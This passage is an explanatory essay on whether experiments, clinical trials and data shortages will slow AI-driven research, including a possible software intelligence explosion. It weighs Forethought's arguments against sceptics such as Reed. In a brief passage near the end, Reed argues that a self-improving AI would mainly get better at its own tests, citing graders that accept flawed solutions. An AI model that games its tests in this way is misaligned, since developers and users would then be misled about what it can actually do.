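Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number τ sets how much physical production matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, output requires both inputs and levels off as intelligence grows. With τ at one half, ρ at −1 and both inputs starting at 1, output starts at 1 and cannot exceed 2, the same limit as for the two-year project. If ρ is positive, output can grow without limit.

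Kording and Marinescu assume a negative ρ, taking its value from a study of how labour and capital combine in manufacturing. They point out that making food takes a cook as well as a recipe, and that no known recipe makes food dramatically more enjoyable. Their evidence that the returns to intelligence level off is less convincing:

| Evidence | Another explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year, even with more researchers and better computers | The remaining problems may need better thinking, not more data or equipment |
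| A long-running study of children with IQs above 140 found that they were not all very successful, and the study had turned away two future Nobel Prize winners | IQ tests may have missed some of the abilities that matter |
| Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time | Those chatbots were much weaker than today's AI systems |

Both models also use a fixed list of tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that better reasoning changes the list, since a good enough thinker would need fewer and shorter experiments. If the thinking in the two-year project became instant and better experimental design removed three quarters of the waiting, the project would take three months, which is eight times as fast. If it removed 90 percent of the waiting, the project would go 20 times as fast. So the forecast depends mostly on how much of the waiting better reasoning can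 remove, which neither model estimates.

### Designing drugs and testing them

The two kinds of time are easier to separate in drug development, because designing a drug and testing it in patients are distinct stages. The AI results of 2025 mostly saved time at the start. Google's AI co-scientist took two days to reach a hypothesis about bacteria, but laboratory work had already shown the hypothesis to be right. Only a trial in patients can show whether the glaucoma drug that FutureHouse's Robin proposed protects sight.

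Automated laboratories can shorten the preparation and analysis of experiments. Suppose an experiment takes five days to prepare and analyse, plus ten days for the cells to grow. If robots and AI eliminate those five days, the experiment takes ten days instead of 15. Twenty experiments that each depend on the one before will still take 200 days, but twenty independent ones can run at the same time and finish in ten. Amodei thinks most of biology's major discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once.

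Clinical trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy, but Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. Statistics support this explanation, since smaller benefits take more patients to detect. If half of patients recover without treatment and a drug raises the recovery rate to 55 percent, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit by the usual standard. If the drug raises the rate to 90 percent, they need fewer than 20. Better knowledge when designing a drug can therefore reduce the data needed to test it. Amodei notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks about two months would have been possible.

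A small trial can't show that a drug is safe. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case. Slow effects are even harder to test. Showing that a drug works against ageing might take decades, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts how long people will live. Stored blood samples from people who have since died might help to identify such a sign, because researchers wouldn't have to wait to learn how long those people lived. But they would still have to show that a drug that changes the sign also lengthens life.

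Improving drug design may increase the number of new drugs more than it shortens the time each one takes. If a company spent four years designing each drug and eight years testing it, instant design would cut the total only from twelve years to eight. But if better design also raised the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs.

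### Could AI development run short of data?

Nearly all AI experiments run on computers, so AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. Some researchers therefore expect AI systems to improve AI software faster and faster, which they call a software intelligence explosion. This may have begun in a small way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a heavily redacted study in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

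One objection is that researchers can only find out which ideas work by running experiments, which need a lot of computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* replies that thought can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest.

A shortage of data is a separate problem. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides it into three:

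| Shortage | What is missing | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | More data of a kind the developer already has | More programming exercises of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of the same skills | An expert's step-by-step solutions to hard problems |
| Coverage | Skills that the data don't show at all | How to operate the machines in a factory |

With today's methods, an AI might need millions of examples of every job, and collecting them could take decades. Forethought expects AI systems to avoid this delay by inventing a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. People show that such learning is possible. Once the algorithm exists, 1,000 people who do the same job could record themselves at work for four months and provide over 300 years of experience. On this view, AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within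 about a year.

Forethought argues that an algorithm developed inside a data centre could work in the outside world, because learning algorithms generalise well even though trained networks generalise poorly. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound.

The distinction is useful, but these examples support only part of the argument. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed, and transformers usually train on enormous collections of text or images. Both show that an algorithm can work in a new field when data are plentiful. Forethought's argument requires an algorithm that still works when data are scarce, and its only example of that is the human brain.

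### Two slowdowns

Forethought concedes that data will slow an intelligence explosion. AI companies now improve their data largely by collecting what people already know, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI systems are better than the best people, there will be nobody left to copy, so the systems will have to produce better examples themselves, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time.

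New techniques cause the other slowdown. Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs that involve it. If an AI invents a replacement, almost nothing will have been written about it. Since current models need many examples to learn anything well, the AI may be worse than people at working with its own invention. It could write the missing material itself, but that takes time and computing power.

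Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from speeding up, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose four successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If each takes 50% longer, they will take 18, 9, 4.5 and 2.25 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the total time.

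This depends on the handicap staying the same. If it doubled with each step, each of the four improvements would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. It seems plausible that the handicap from missing explanations would stay constant, because every new technique starts without explanations. This is less obvious for the handicap from the quality of examples, because as AI systems move further beyond people, it may become harder for anyone, including the systems, to tell which examples are better.

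### Experience that nobody has recorded

Sceptics doubt that AI systems could get that far. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that AI research requires many skills that people learn only through experience, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing or running a computing cluster the size of a small city. Hardly anyone has recorded how they do these things. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed would expect the recording to take months and the first attempt to fail.

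Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, sees a similar limit in his work. Building tasks that teach a model to resist attacks requires experts in attacking models, and there are few such experts. He told Transformer that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Forethought accepts that missing data could significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research by itself. It expects less trouble after that, because developers can watch their systems work, find out what goes wrong and create data to fix it. This argument is reasonable for programming and running experiments, but weaker for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

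Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI improving itself in isolation would only get better at its own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed notes that on one programming benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepted.

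Reed thinks a more efficient learner wouldn't help, because the relevant data don't exist for most jobs. People have written plenty about how to run a company or negotiate a treaty, but there is hardly any step-by-step record of people doing it. Training on such writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Some data can't exist in advance. For example, nobody knows whether customers will buy a new product until someone offers it to them.

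The argument is strong against an AI with no contact with the outside world, but AI companies have customers and can test their systems on real work. New employees start without a record of the job and learn by doing it, and an AI that learned as efficiently could do the same. Reed replies that nobody can develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Forethought would develop it on some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones and on a few physical tasks. They disagree about whether a few physical tasks would be enough.

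Self-driving cars suggest that the need for new data may set the pace of AI progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited in *Transformer*, compare them with AlphaZero, which mastered chess within hours. Self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how fast developers can learn from each round of road testing. But nobody has yet tried to build one with a system that learns as efficiently as a teenager, who needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

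Companies may also refuse to share their data, because the data set them apart from competitors. Forethought expects AI developers to offer large payments, or to train a separate system that only the company providing the data may use. A separate system protects the company, but AI would have to learn the same job again for each employer.

According to Transformer, both optimists and sceptics mostly expect advanced AI to transform the world eventually. The optimists think this transformation could begin within months of AI automating its own research, while the sceptics think it might take five years, twenty or more.

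### Tasks without a quick check

AI systems are still better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, partly because of a shortage of data. A program that proves theorems can learn from millions of checked attempts, but one that proposes research directions might get only a few results a year. Those results would depend on luck and on how well people carried out the research.

Newsroom America reports that models continue to improve quickly on tasks that a computer can check. But when METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

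Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that AI can be worse at some tasks without improving more slowly at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though he allows that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He also suggests that finding a better learning algorithm is probably a checkable task. A developer can measure how many examples an algorithm needs to learn something, but only on the tasks the developer chose, so this doesn't fully answer Reed.

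In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. If they are right, even an AI that needed very little data could take a long time to transform most industries.

### What evidence would help?

Most of these disagreements concern things that people could measure:

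| Point in dispute | Result that would favour rapid progress | Result that would favour slow progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can better reasoning replace experiments? | Laboratories using AI need far fewer rounds of experiments per discovery | They choose experiments faster but need just as many rounds |
| Do efficient learning algorithms transfer? | An algorithm developed on digital tasks learns a physical job in about as many hours as a person | It needs hundreds of times as many hours |
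| Does unrecorded experience matter? | AI systems match experienced staff after reading a company's documents | They catch up only after months of doing the job |
| Do internal tests reflect real ability? | Gains on a developer's tests predict gains in customers' work | Scores rise but customers see little improvement |
| Does the handicap from new techniques grow? | Models learn each new technique from about as few examples as the last | Each new technique takes more examples than the last |

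To test the first point fairly, a laboratory could randomly assign projects to AI-designed or human-designed experiments, then record how many rounds each project needed and how long it spent waiting. Counting only successful projects would make either method look better than it is.

For the second, somebody other than the developers should choose the physical job, and only after the algorithm is finished. Otherwise the developers might adjust the algorithm to suit that job.

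AI companies could start on the last point now by testing a model on several techniques invented after its training ended and counting how many worked examples it needs before it can use each one.
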